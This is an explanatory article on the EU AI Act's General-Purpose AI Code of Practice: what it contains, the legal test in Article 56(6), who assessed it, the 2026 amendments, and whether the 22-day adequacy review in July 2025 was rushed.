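# How the EU assessed its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as adequate

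## What is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and why did it need an assessment?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of rules for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On 1 August 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, declared the Code adequate in an opinion, C(2025) 5361. The European Artificial Intelligence Board (the Board), on which each member state has one representative, did the same in a separate document. Both found that the Code covers the duties that Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, place on these companies. Those duties began to apply the next day, and a company that signed the Code could now point to its adherence as a way of demonstrating compliance. The Code itself stayed non-binding, as CADE's *EU Commission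 endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* noted. Both bodies assessed only the Code's text, not whether any company followed it.

### General-purpose AI models and their providers' duties

The AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. ChatGPT is a system, a product that people use, and the GPT model inside it is a component that other companies can also build into their own products. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems, according to the notes to *Annex XII* in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act. Commission guidelines add a rough numerical test of more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) during training, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins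 in *EU AI Act* (2025).

The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model or commissions one and places it on the EU market. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers on these models that the duties apply wherever the company is based. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider, but only for its own modifications.

A smaller group of providers has further obligations because their models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, a risk specific to the most powerful general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines this risk as covering significant effects on the EU market that come from a model's reach, as well as actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, where that harm can spread at scale. The Commission can add models to this group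 by designation, based on factors such as test results, the number of users and the tools a model can operate.

The table below lists the eight duties the assessment had to measure the Code against. The Article 53 rows follow the European Commission's *Article 53*, an official display of the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026. The Article 55 rows draw on a copy of the *EU AI Act* and a one-page summary, Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024).

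| Provision | Duty | Who owes it | Chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53(1)(a) | Draw up technical documentation of the model, covering training, testing and evaluation results; keep it up to date; supply it to the AI Office and national authorities on request | All providers, except for open-source models without systemic risk | Transparency |
| 53(1)(b) | Give companies that build the model into their AI systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties | All providers, with the same exception | Transparency |
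| 53(1)(c) | Put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rightsholders' opt-outs | All providers | Copyright |
| 53(1)(d) | Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on the AI Office's template | All providers | None |
| 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Safety and Security |
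| 55(1)(b) | Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources | Providers of models with systemic risk | Safety and Security |
| 55(1)(c) | Track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay | Providers of models with systemic risk | Safety and Security |
| 55(1)(d) | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Providers of models with systemic risk | Safety and Security |

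The open-source exception applies only if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the model's parameters along with information on its architecture and use. Providers that qualify must still have the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

That summary is the only duty in the table without its own chapter in the Code. Article 56, the Act's provision on codes of practice, lists the summary's level of detail among the issues codes should cover, as Holistic AI's *Article 56* shows. But the AI Office wrote the template for the summary itself, and every provider has to use it whether or not it signs the Code.

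### Why the Act uses a code of practice

None of these duties comes with a method. Article 55(1)(b), for example, requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how to measure them or how much mitigation is enough. Copyright raises the same difficulty. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament, describe rightsholders who want strict technical limits on the use of their works in training and providers who want more freedom. They thought a code could have drawn on both approaches, given the legal uncertainties.

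EU product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that a European standardisation organisation, such as CEN or CENELEC, draws up at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it complies with the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. These organisations draft standards by consensus, and the process takes years. When the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, no harmonised standard covered them, and the Commission had not yet requested one.

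Under Article 53(4), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published", and the Act still contained this wording after its revision in July 2026. Adhering to a code does not give a provider the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

Codes of practice were a late addition to the AI Act. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council (the member states' governments) and the European Parliament each drafted some, but neither draft included codes of practice. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed binding developers of these models to untested rules and proposed obligatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Apparently because of that paper, codes of practice were added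 to the text in closed negotiations between the institutions. The final Act left them voluntary, but a provider that does not follow one has to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

### Who wrote the Code

Article 56 gives the AI Office the task of encouraging and facilitating codes of practice. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and was created by a Commission decision of 24 January 2024. It is hardly a separate body in law, because the Act's definition, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, treats a reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. It can demand information from providers and evaluate their models. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers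 from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to draft the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk: how to identify and assess it, how to mitigate it technically, and how a company should govern it. According to the drafters' statement accompanying their third draft, reprinted in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, including the absence of financial interests, and considered gender and geographic diversity. They worked unpaid. Most had backgrounds in computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. A majority held posts outside the EU, at universities and a think tank in the United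 States, Britain and Canada.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that over 1,000 stakeholders commented on the code, including model providers, small firms, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society groups. Marcelin and Apraxine cite a Commission figure of nearly 1,400 participants for the first round alone, so the two counts probably measure different things. An opening consultation in 2024 drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336. Only providers had their own workshops with the chairs.

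Three drafts of the Code came out between November 2024 and March 2025. The third had 18 commitments, 16 of them for models with systemic risk. The final version, which had 12 commitments in total, came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

Nobody voted on the Code, and its chairs, unlike the organisations that write harmonised standards, did not have to seek consensus, so they could keep a rule that many participants opposed. According to Marcelin and Apraxine, some industry representatives complained that measures went beyond the scope of the Act, while others welcomed the changes. They also found that civil society groups acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied.

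### Three chapters, 12 commitments

The Code consists of three separately authored documents, one for each chapter. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. Each chapter contains commitments that signatories make and, under each commitment, measures, which are the concrete steps that fulfil it. The numbering restarts in each chapter, so each has its own Commitment 1.

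The Transparency and Copyright chapters contain one commitment each. Under the Transparency commitment, signatories commit to documenting their models, giving the information to companies that build on them and, on request, to the AI Office, and keeping the records accurate and secure. The Code provides a standard Model Documentation Form for this. Under the Copyright commitment, signatories commit to drawing up, updating and implementing a copyright policy. Its five measures cover practical matters such as how signatories' web crawlers treat opt-outs and how rightsholders can complain.

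The Safety and Security chapter contains the other ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists in full. A signatory first adopts a Safety and Security Framework, a document on how it will manage systemic risk (Commitment 1). It then identifies its model's systemic risks (2) and analyses each of them through methods including model evaluations, risk modelling and monitoring after release (3). Next it decides whether the risks are acceptable under criteria it has set itself, and whether to go ahead (4).

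Safety mitigations (5) and protection against theft and unauthorised access (6) must both keep the risks acceptable throughout the model's life. Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. Before placing a model on the market, the signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report on the model and its risks (7). The remaining commitments cover the allocation of responsibility inside the company (8), the reporting of serious incidents (9), and record-keeping, with summaries published where necessary (10).

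Commitment 8 shows how the Code's commitments and measures fit together. Providers commit to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk, give those people resources, and promote a healthy risk culture, and one measure corresponds to each part. Measure 8.1, the most detailed, names four kinds of responsibility that a provider must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The measures narrow the Act's broad duties considerably, but they leave plenty to interpretation. In October 2026, more than a year after the endorsement, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sought to establish how Commitment 8 should be interpreted, and concentrated on Measure 8.1 because it most needed clarification.

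Marcelin and Apraxine count 40 measures in the Code. Three are in the Transparency chapter and five in the Copyright chapter. The other 32, four fifths of the total, are in the Safety and Security chapter, which applies to only a handful of companies.

Most of the large American developers have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and so has France's Mistral AI. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it complies on transparency and copyright.

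### Why the text needed a public judgement

Thirteen outside experts wrote the Code, the companies that would sign it took part in the drafting, and no legislature approved the wording. The Code's own objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". If a signature had been enough, providers could have relied on terms they had helped to shape, without any public authority comparing those terms with the law. Article 56(6) of the Act therefore called for an assessment of whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended that rule.

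The judgement also mattered to companies that had not signed the Code. They have to satisfy the AI Office that their own methods are adequate. Latham & Watkins expected the Office, for practical reasons, to look for something comparable to the Code, even though holding non-signatories to its exact requirements would undermine its voluntary nature. If the Code fell short of the Act, these companies' methods could fall short too.

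In 2025 the Act assigned this assessment to the AI Office and the Board jointly. The Board is an advisory body created by the AI Act, and it first met in September 2024. Chaired by a member state, it advises on guidelines and draft rules and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. The AI Office serves as its secretariat, according to the European Commission's page about the Board. The AI Office had also run the drafting process and picked its chairs. The Board was the only assessor from outside the Commission, and it relied on staff work from the office whose project it was assessing.

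## Who had to assess the Code, and against what test?

In August 2025, Article 56(6) of the AI Act governed the assessment of codes of practice. Its original wording, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, required "the AI Office and the Board" to assess whether codes "cover the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55", publish their assessment of the codes' "adequacy", and regularly monitor whether the companies that joined a code were achieving its objectives. Separately, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under the control of a committee of member states, and so give the code "general validity" across the EU.

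Paragraph 6 did not define adequacy, and it set no method or deadline of its own. Assessors had to look for criteria in the rest of Article 56.

### What a code had to contain

Article 56(2) required the AI Office and the Board to "aim to ensure" that codes cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It listed four issues that belong to this coverage:

- how providers keep their technical documentation, and the information they give to companies building on their models, up to date
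- how detailed the public summary of training content should be
- what types of systemic risk exist at EU level, and where they come from
- how providers should assess, manage and document those risks

For the last issue, the provision also required the measures to be proportionate to the risks and to take their severity and probability into account. The measures also had to reflect the different ways risks can arise between the company that trains a model and the people who eventually use it.

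Article 56(4) required the AI Office and the Board to aim for a code with clear objectives and with commitments or measures that would achieve them, including key performance indicators (measurable signs of whether a commitment is working) "as appropriate". They also had to aim for a code that took due account of everyone with an interest in it, including the people whom AI affects. Under Article 56(5), the AI Office had to aim to have participants report to it regularly on their actions and the results. These reporting commitments had to reflect differences in size and capacity between companies.

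All three paragraphs use the phrase "aim to ensure", which obliged the AI Office and the Board only to try, so a code that lacked one of these features did not fail automatically. The Commission could therefore accept a Code without performance indicators. Paragraph 6 was stricter because it required a judgement, but only on whether codes cover Articles 53 and 55.

The February 2024 draft of this provision, archived as *Article 52e* (2024), required the assessors to check whether codes cover the obligations "including the issues listed in paragraph 2". The final Article 56(6) omits those words. The legislators may have thought them superfluous, since paragraph 2 already treats its four issues as part of the obligations. However, they kept a very similar phrase in Article 56(9), on the common rules that the Commission could issue if no adequate code existed. On a strict reading, then, the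 assessors only had to compare the Code with Articles 53 and 55, and could leave aside the list in paragraph 2.

### Coverage, sufficiency and effectiveness

Calling a code "adequate" could mean at least three things, and the duty in Article 55(1)(c) to report serious incidents "without undue delay" illustrates how they differ.

- Under a coverage test, the assessor checks whether the code addresses each duty. The Code has a commitment on reporting serious incidents, so it passes.
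- Under a sufficiency test, the assessor checks whether a company that did everything in the text would satisfy the duty. Here the Code passes only if reporting at the speed it allows really is reporting without undue delay.
- Under an effectiveness test, the assessor checks whether the text would reduce risk. Companies could report every incident on time and the Code could still fail, for instance because nobody acted on the reports.

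The word "cover" supports the coverage test, and the wording for a different kind of code makes this clearer. Since July 2026, Article 50(7) has required the Commission to assess "whether adherence to those codes of practice is adequate to ensure compliance" for codes on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which is a sufficiency test. The legislators rewrote Article 50(7) and Article 56(6) in consecutive points of the same amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, and they kept "cover" in Article 56(6). A 2026 text cannot prove what the legislators of 2024 meant, but it does show that the legislators of 2026, with both provisions in front of them, chose different words for the two kinds of code.

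The word "adequacy" offers some support for sufficiency. Article 55(2) requires providers that follow neither a code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". An adequate means there is one that achieves compliance, and "alternative" implies that a code is another such means. The same paragraph lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, which would make little sense if a code only had to mention each duty. But in Article 56(6), "adequacy" is most naturally read as the name for the result of the coverage check, because the sentence about publishing the assessment of adequacy comes straight after the sentence about coverage and adds no further criterion.

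The difference between the two tests also depends on the duty. For technical documentation, an assessor can compare the Code's list of contents with the Act's list. Other duties set a standard of quality. Article 55(1)(d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and Article 55(1)(a) requires evaluation methods "reflecting the state of the art". An assessor needs some view of what level of protection is adequate to decide whether a code covers the cybersecurity duty. Otherwise, a single sentence promising good security would pass. The requirement in paragraph 2 that risk measures be proportionate has the same effect. The best reading is therefore a coverage test that needs a judgement of substance wherever the duty sets a standard. This judgement is most demanding for the systemic-risk duties in Article 55.

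Effectiveness is the test with the least support. Article 56(6) comes closest to it in the separate task of monitoring whether participants achieve a code's objectives and how codes contribute to the proper application of the Act. Much of the evidence for this monitoring would come from the reports on outcomes under paragraph 5. No such evidence could exist for the Code on 1 August 2025, because the duties only began to apply the next day. Even this monitoring measures a code against its own objectives, which a company could meet without making its models much safer.

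### The test that the Commission applied

The Commission's opinion concluded that the Code "adequately covers the obligations" in Articles 53 and 55 and "meets the aims according to Article 56", as quoted by the compliance company Dastra (2025). The first finding is the coverage test with "adequately" added. Article 56(6) did not join "adequately" to "covers", and the combination leaves open how demanding the Commission meant to be, because "covers" alone would have been enough to say that no duty was missing.

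The second half of the finding went beyond what paragraph 6 strictly required by covering aims that other paragraphs of Article 56 set for a code. According to CADE, the Commission found that the Code sets clear objectives (paragraph 4) and that its reporting commitments are adequate for current implementation (paragraph 5).

The summary in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) suggests that the Commission worked through the Act duty by duty, as an assessor testing for coverage would. The summary links the Code's commitments to the documentation list in Annex XI, to incident reporting under Article 55(1)(c) and to cybersecurity under Article 55(1)(d). The conclusion contains no finding that the Code will reduce systemic risk, or that a company complies with the Act by following the Code.

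The Commission was less careful in its publicity. On its web page, the Commission calls the Code an "adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance and says signatories can show they comply "by adhering to the code". A company reading only that page could reasonably conclude that the Commission had tested whether the Code was sufficient, but the opinion's conclusion is narrower.

### Whether the Commission was the right assessor

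Article 56(6) names the AI Office and the Board as assessors, but the Commission issued the opinion of 1 August 2025. The law firm DLA Piper argued that, under the Act, the AI Office and the Board had to assess a code, and the Commission's only role was to decide afterwards whether to approve it.

Public descriptions blurred these roles. Dastra wrote in July 2025 that the Code was still subject to assessment by the member states and the Commission, which might approve it through an "adequacy decision" by the AI Office and the Board. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* (2025) calls the two findings "so-called adequacy decisions". Article 56 does not use that term, and it separates approval from assessment.

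The wording gives some support to DLA Piper's reading. Article 56(6) used "AI Office" for assessing and, a few lines away, "Commission" for approving, which would be odd if both names meant the same actor. The February 2024 draft made the same distinction. The legislators could also name the Commission as assessor when they wanted to, as in Article 55(2), which has providers submit their alternative means of compliance "for assessment by the Commission".

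Article 3(47) defeats the argument, at least as far as the Commission is concerned, because it treats a reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. This definition applies to the whole regulation, with no exception for Article 56, so paragraph 6 of that article required the Commission and the Board to assess the Code.

Under this reading, the two names refer to the same actor but can still distinguish kinds of act. The Act mostly uses "AI Office" for the day-to-day work on codes, such as inviting participants and receiving their reports, and "Commission" when it confers the power to adopt an implementing act. That power belongs to the institution and follows a formal procedure, so the legislators had a reason to name the institution there.

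The definition does not cover the Board, however. In 2025 the Board was a joint assessor, so an opinion from the Commission alone would not have been enough. The Board issued a separate document, which the Commission's page on the Board lists as its "AI Board Adequacy Assessment". Article 56(6) required the two bodies to publish "their assessment", in the singular, which fits one joint document better than two separate ones. Publishing two was a small departure, since both bodies reached the same conclusion and both documents are public.

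Article 56 had no rule for a disagreement between the Board and the Commission. Only a negative finding by the AI Office could lead to common rules under paragraph 9, so if the Board had found the Code inadequate and the Commission had found it adequate, the Board's view would have had no formal consequence.

DLA Piper's objection also somewhat weakens the claim that the member states assessed the Code. They sit on the Board, but the Board only advises. Member states have more direct control over the Commission in the examination procedure, where a committee of their representatives votes on a draft implementing act. The Commission would have needed that procedure to approve the Code and give it general validity, but not to issue an opinion.

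### If no adequate code had been ready

Article 56(9) allowed but did not require the Commission to adopt common rules for Articles 53 and 55 by implementing act if no code could be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. Unlike the Code, these rules would have been binding. The deadline applied only to finalising a code, so the Commission could arguably still have adopted common rules if the AI Office had found the Code inadequate after August 2025.

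### What changed in July 2026

The amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, replaced Article 56(6). According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July. The table compares the two versions of the paragraph.

| Part of Article 56(6) | Wording in August 2025 | Wording since 27 July 2026 |
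|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | "The AI Office and the Board shall assess" | "The Commission, taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board, shall assess" |
| Test | Whether codes "cover the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55" | The same words |
| Who publishes the result | "They shall publish their assessment of the adequacy" | "The Commission shall publish its assessment of the adequacy" |
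| Who monitors participants | "The AI Office and the Board" | "The Commission and the Board" |
| Approval with general validity | The Commission "may, by way of an implementing act, approve a code" | Deleted |

Replacing "AI Office" with "Commission" made little legal difference, because Article 3(47) already equated the two and the amending regulation did not change that definition. The change mainly aligned the wording with what had happened in 2025.

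The Board used to be a joint assessor and is now an adviser whose opinion the Commission must weigh seriously but need not follow. Paragraph 6 does not require the Commission to explain itself if it departs from that opinion. The same regulation gives national authorities a stronger right than the Board has under Article 56. Under the new Article 75(2a), they can ask the AI Office to look into a suspected infringement involving certain AI systems. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of such a request and, if it decides not to use its powers, must give its reasons within four months.

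In 2025 both assessors had to publish their assessment, but now only the Commission must. Article 56(6) does not require anyone to publish the Board's opinion. Outsiders might therefore learn of a Board objection to a future version of the Code only if the Board or the Commission chose to disclose it.

This change probably had little to do with how the Board handled the Code, because the legislators seem to have given the Board a standard role in several places. The amending regulation uses the same formula, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", in Article 50(7), on codes for labelling AI-generated content, and in Article 72(3), on guidance for monitoring high-risk AI systems once they are in use. The new rule would not have changed the result in 2025, since the two bodies agreed, but it will govern the assessment of any revised Code.

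The new paragraph makes the Board's role in monitoring unclear. The first sentence makes the Commission and the Board jointly responsible for monitoring whether participants achieve a code's objectives. The second sentence, on adequacy, also gives the Commission the task of monitoring "the achievement of their objectives", with the Board only advising. The old paragraph had the same repetition, but it caused no confusion because both sentences named the same two bodies. One possible reading is that both bodies monitor what participants do, and the Commission alone decides what this means for the code's adequacy.

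The legislators changed nothing else in Article 56. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that paragraphs 2 and 4 still require the AI Office and the Board to aim for codes that cover the duties and set clear objectives. The Board therefore still shares responsibility for what goes into a code, but only the Commission decides whether the code is adequate.

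Paragraph 9 also still refers to the AI Office. It lets the Commission adopt common rules if the AI Office deems a code "not adequate following its assessment under paragraph 6". But paragraph 6 no longer mentions an assessment by the AI Office. If the AI Office and the Commission were separate actors, as DLA Piper's argument requires, this condition would refer to an assessment that nobody makes. It still works only because Article 3(47) treats the two as one.

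## How was the assessment carried out in July 2025, and was it rushed?

The Commission published the final Code on Thursday 10 July 2025 and declared it adequate on Friday 1 August. The assessors therefore had the final text for 22 days, 16 of them weekdays. Article 56 of the Act called for a finished code by 2 May, which would have left 91 days for review before 1 August. The drafters were 69 days late, and the time for review shrank by the same amount.

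The timetable had begun to slip in the winter. The third draft was due in the week of 17 February but came out on 11 March, according to *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a report by the Brussels news service Agence Europe. At the end of March, the European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still listed the final text and its assessment for "from May 2025" and gave no duration for the assessment.

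| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | Deadline for the Code under Article 56 |
| 30 June 2025 | Fourth meeting of the Board |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final Code |
| 18 July 2025 | The Commission publishes guidelines on which models and companies the duties cover |
| 24 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the template for the public summary of training content |
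| 1 August 2025 | The Commission adopts its opinion and announces that the Board has reached the same conclusion |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply |

The template was also late. The Commission had planned to adopt it in the second quarter of 2025, but *EU's General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance* (2025), a note by the law firm Skadden, dates it to 24 July. Providers saw the final version nine days before they had to start complying. The AI Office was therefore finishing other documents for the same deadline while it reviewed the Code.

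The AI Office invited providers to sign the Code while the review was still running. By Monday 4 August, one weekend after the finding, the European Commission listed 26 signatories to the whole Code, plus xAI for one chapter, so most of them must have decided in July, before they knew the result. By the last week of the review, a negative finding would have meant telling Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI that the text they had agreed to follow did not cover the law's requirements.

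### The two documents

The Commission's opinion is numbered C(2025) 5361, which marks it as a formal Commission act. The Board publishes its own assessment on its web page, with a link to the opinion.

The Commission wrote its opinion before the Board issued its assessment. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission noted in the opinion that the Board would issue a separate assessment, so it cannot have based its reasoning on the Board's document. The Commission matched the Code's commitments to the Act's duties, concluded that the Code would contribute to the Act's proper application, and noted that the Code remained open to monitoring, evaluation and adaptation.

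It is harder to establish how far the Board reasoned for itself. In a single sentence on its page about the Board, the European Commission reports that both bodies "have confirmed" that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool. That sentence mentions no reservation or additional reason from the Board. The working arrangements also suggest that the two conclusions had a shared origin. Under the rules of procedure that the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) adopted at its first meeting, the AI Office draws up the agenda and sends members the draft opinions they will vote on. Members can make statements before a vote, and the final document has to take these into account, but they normally start from a text that the secretariat has circulated.

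The Board's document therefore probably began as an AI Office draft. That would be ordinary for an advisory body without its own staff, and it does not mean that national representatives signed without reading. But the second finding corroborates the first less than it appears to, because the same office probably prepared both documents.

### How the Board decided

The Board's public list shows no meeting between 30 June and 24 October 2025. The Commission published the code ten days after the 30 June meeting, so the Board could not have assessed the published text there, although members may have discussed a near-final version. The Board most likely used a written procedure, in which members vote by correspondence.

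The September 2024 rules allow this for any document within the Board's remit. The AI Office sends out the text and gives members at least five working days to reply. A simple majority of members decides, and a member state that does not reply counts as agreeing. If a majority would rather discuss the matter in person, they can stop the procedure, and the AI Office must then call a meeting as soon as possible.

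The rule on silence affects how much weight the Board's finding deserves, because a document can pass even if most member states never answer. The vote on the Code would have fallen in late July, when many ministries are thinly staffed. If some states did not reply, the Board would have spoken for all 27 although only some had actively approved.

Before a written vote, the Chair and the AI Office may also invite comments on the draft, for which members must have at least 14 days. With five working days for voting, the process takes three weeks. To finish by 1 August, the AI Office would have had to send out a draft assessment by about 11 July, one day after the Code came out. This was possible only if staff had written most of the assessment before the Code was final. Otherwise, the Board skipped the formal comment round or gathered views informally through its sub-group on general-purpose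 models. In any of these cases, national experts had little time to put objections in writing and see the AI Office respond.

These rules may have changed before July. At its 24 March 2025 meeting, the Board set up a sub-group to review them, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025).

The Board's web page gives no vote count and does not name the procedure. Under the rules, the AI Office must publish the agenda, participants and minutes of meetings, but after a written vote it only has to inform the members of the outcome. A member state could therefore have voted against the Code without the public learning of it. Dissent in meetings can also be hard to trace, because the members agreed in March 2025 that anyone who wanted their position in the minutes would have to ask for this explicitly when speaking.

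### Criticism of the Code and criticism of the review

The Commission faced complaints about the Code's lateness and final wording, but these did not concern the 22-day review. Agence Europe's *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission* reported that industry, model providers and NGOs had long been waiting for the text. Those groups wanted the process to end sooner, and a longer review would have delayed it further.

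A group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim Van Sparrentak, alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals of material on public transparency and a weakening of the provisions on risk assessment and mitigation, according to *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, a report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. As co-chairs of the Parliament's working group on the Act, Benifei and McNamara nevertheless welcomed the finished Code as timely and practical, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

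Their allegation is still relevant to the review. If the drafters changed important provisions just before publication, the assessors had only those 22 days to consider the changes, however well they knew the earlier drafts.

In March 2025, after the AI Office had presented the third draft of the Code along with several guidelines and other texts it was preparing, several Board members called for more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods. They were talking about the whole programme of work under the Act, four months before the review of the Code. But they would have to help assess the Code, and they already felt short of time.

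Digital Policy Alert's timeline shows a consultation on the third draft but none between the final text and the adequacy finding. Rightsholders, researchers and companies could comment on what the Code should contain, but nobody asked them whether the finished text covered Articles 53 and 55. Article 56(6) did not require such a consultation, and three weeks would have left little time for one.

The assessors also finished one day before the duties began to apply. If they had found a gap, the drafters would have had no time to fill it, and the Commission would have had to either endorse an incomplete text or let the date pass without an endorsed code.

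Article 56(6) set no deadline for the assessment, and the European Commission had announced on 10 July that the AI Office would be able to enforce the rules against new models only a year after they began to apply, and against existing ones only after two years. A finding in September would therefore probably have done signatories little practical harm. The Commission did have reasons to hurry, since companies wanted to know where they stood when the rules began to apply on 2 August, and without an adequate code it would have come under pressure to write binding common rules under Article 56(9). But these were reasons of convenience, and the Commission could have decided that another month of review was more important.

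### The reply that the assessors already knew the text

The AI Office was already well prepared when the review began on 10 July, which counts against the charge of haste. It had organised the drafting since the summer of 2024, when it launched its call for participants, and had coordinated the discussions and documented their outcomes. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) dates the first draft to 14 November 2024, more than eight months before the finding. *From Code to Compliance*, a paper from the think tank interface, counts four iterations on which participants gave feedback. The European Commission puts the total at more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

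Member states got less detailed but still regular updates on the process. The AI Office briefed the Board in December 2024, and the chairs were due to meet the Board's sub-group on general-purpose models in January and March 2025. The AI Office was to present the third draft to the Board and the sub-group in an online briefing on 3 April.

The Commission cited this involvement in its reply to the French Senate, which had criticised how the Code was being drawn up and how transparent the process was. In a letter of 18 August 2025, signed by Commissioner Wopke Hoekstra, the European Commission (2025) wrote that France and all the other member states had been closely involved in the drafting, partly through the Board's sub-group, and had all been able to express their views when they assessed the Code's adequacy. The letter is first-hand evidence that national representatives had a say in the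 assessment itself, but it does not describe the procedure, the time allowed or the views that came in. The Commission was also defending its own process, so it is not a neutral source.

The reply works better for some parts of the Code than for others. People who had followed the drafts could quickly check whether the final Model Documentation Form still contained every item on the Act's list. Familiarity with the third draft was less help with the Safety and Security chapter, because the number of commitments for models with systemic risk fell from 16 in that draft to ten in the final text four months later. The assessors needed to find out what had been merged, moved or deleted, and then judge whether what remained was enough for duties that depend on "the state of the art" or "an adequate level" of protection. They could do this only once they had the final text.

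The reviewers had also helped to run the drafting, so they had little reason to reopen questions they had already watched the chairs settle. This made the review faster for a reason unrelated to diligence. Whether it also made them lenient is a separate question from whether they had enough time.

### The second review, in 2026

A year later the two bodies assessed another code of practice under the AI Act, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. That assessment gives a rough idea of how long such a review takes when the drafters are not months behind. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026) lists the dates of the drafts and the findings.

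| | General-purpose AI code | Code on AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts before the final text | Three | Two |
| Final text published | 10 July 2025 | 10 June 2026 |
| Nearest Board meeting | 30 June 2025, ten days before publication | 11 June 2026, one day after publication |
| Commission's opinion | 1 August 2025, after 22 days | 8 July 2026, after 28 days |
| Board's finding | Announced 1 August 2025, after 22 days | 9 July 2026, after 29 days |
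| Time left before the duties applied | One day | 24 days |

The second review, in 2026, took only about a week longer than the 22 days of the 2025 review, although the assessors had more than three weeks to spare. If the Commission had regarded 22 days as a regrettable emergency, it would probably have used some of that spare time. It seems instead to treat about four weeks as normal for the task. The comparison shows the Commission's practice, but two cases paced by the same institution can't show whether four weeks are enough.

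The 2025 review also involved more work. The Code on general-purpose models covers documentation, copyright, risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity in 40 measures, while the second code concerns transparency duties for AI-generated content. For the size of the text and the difficulty of the subject, the 2025 review was much faster.

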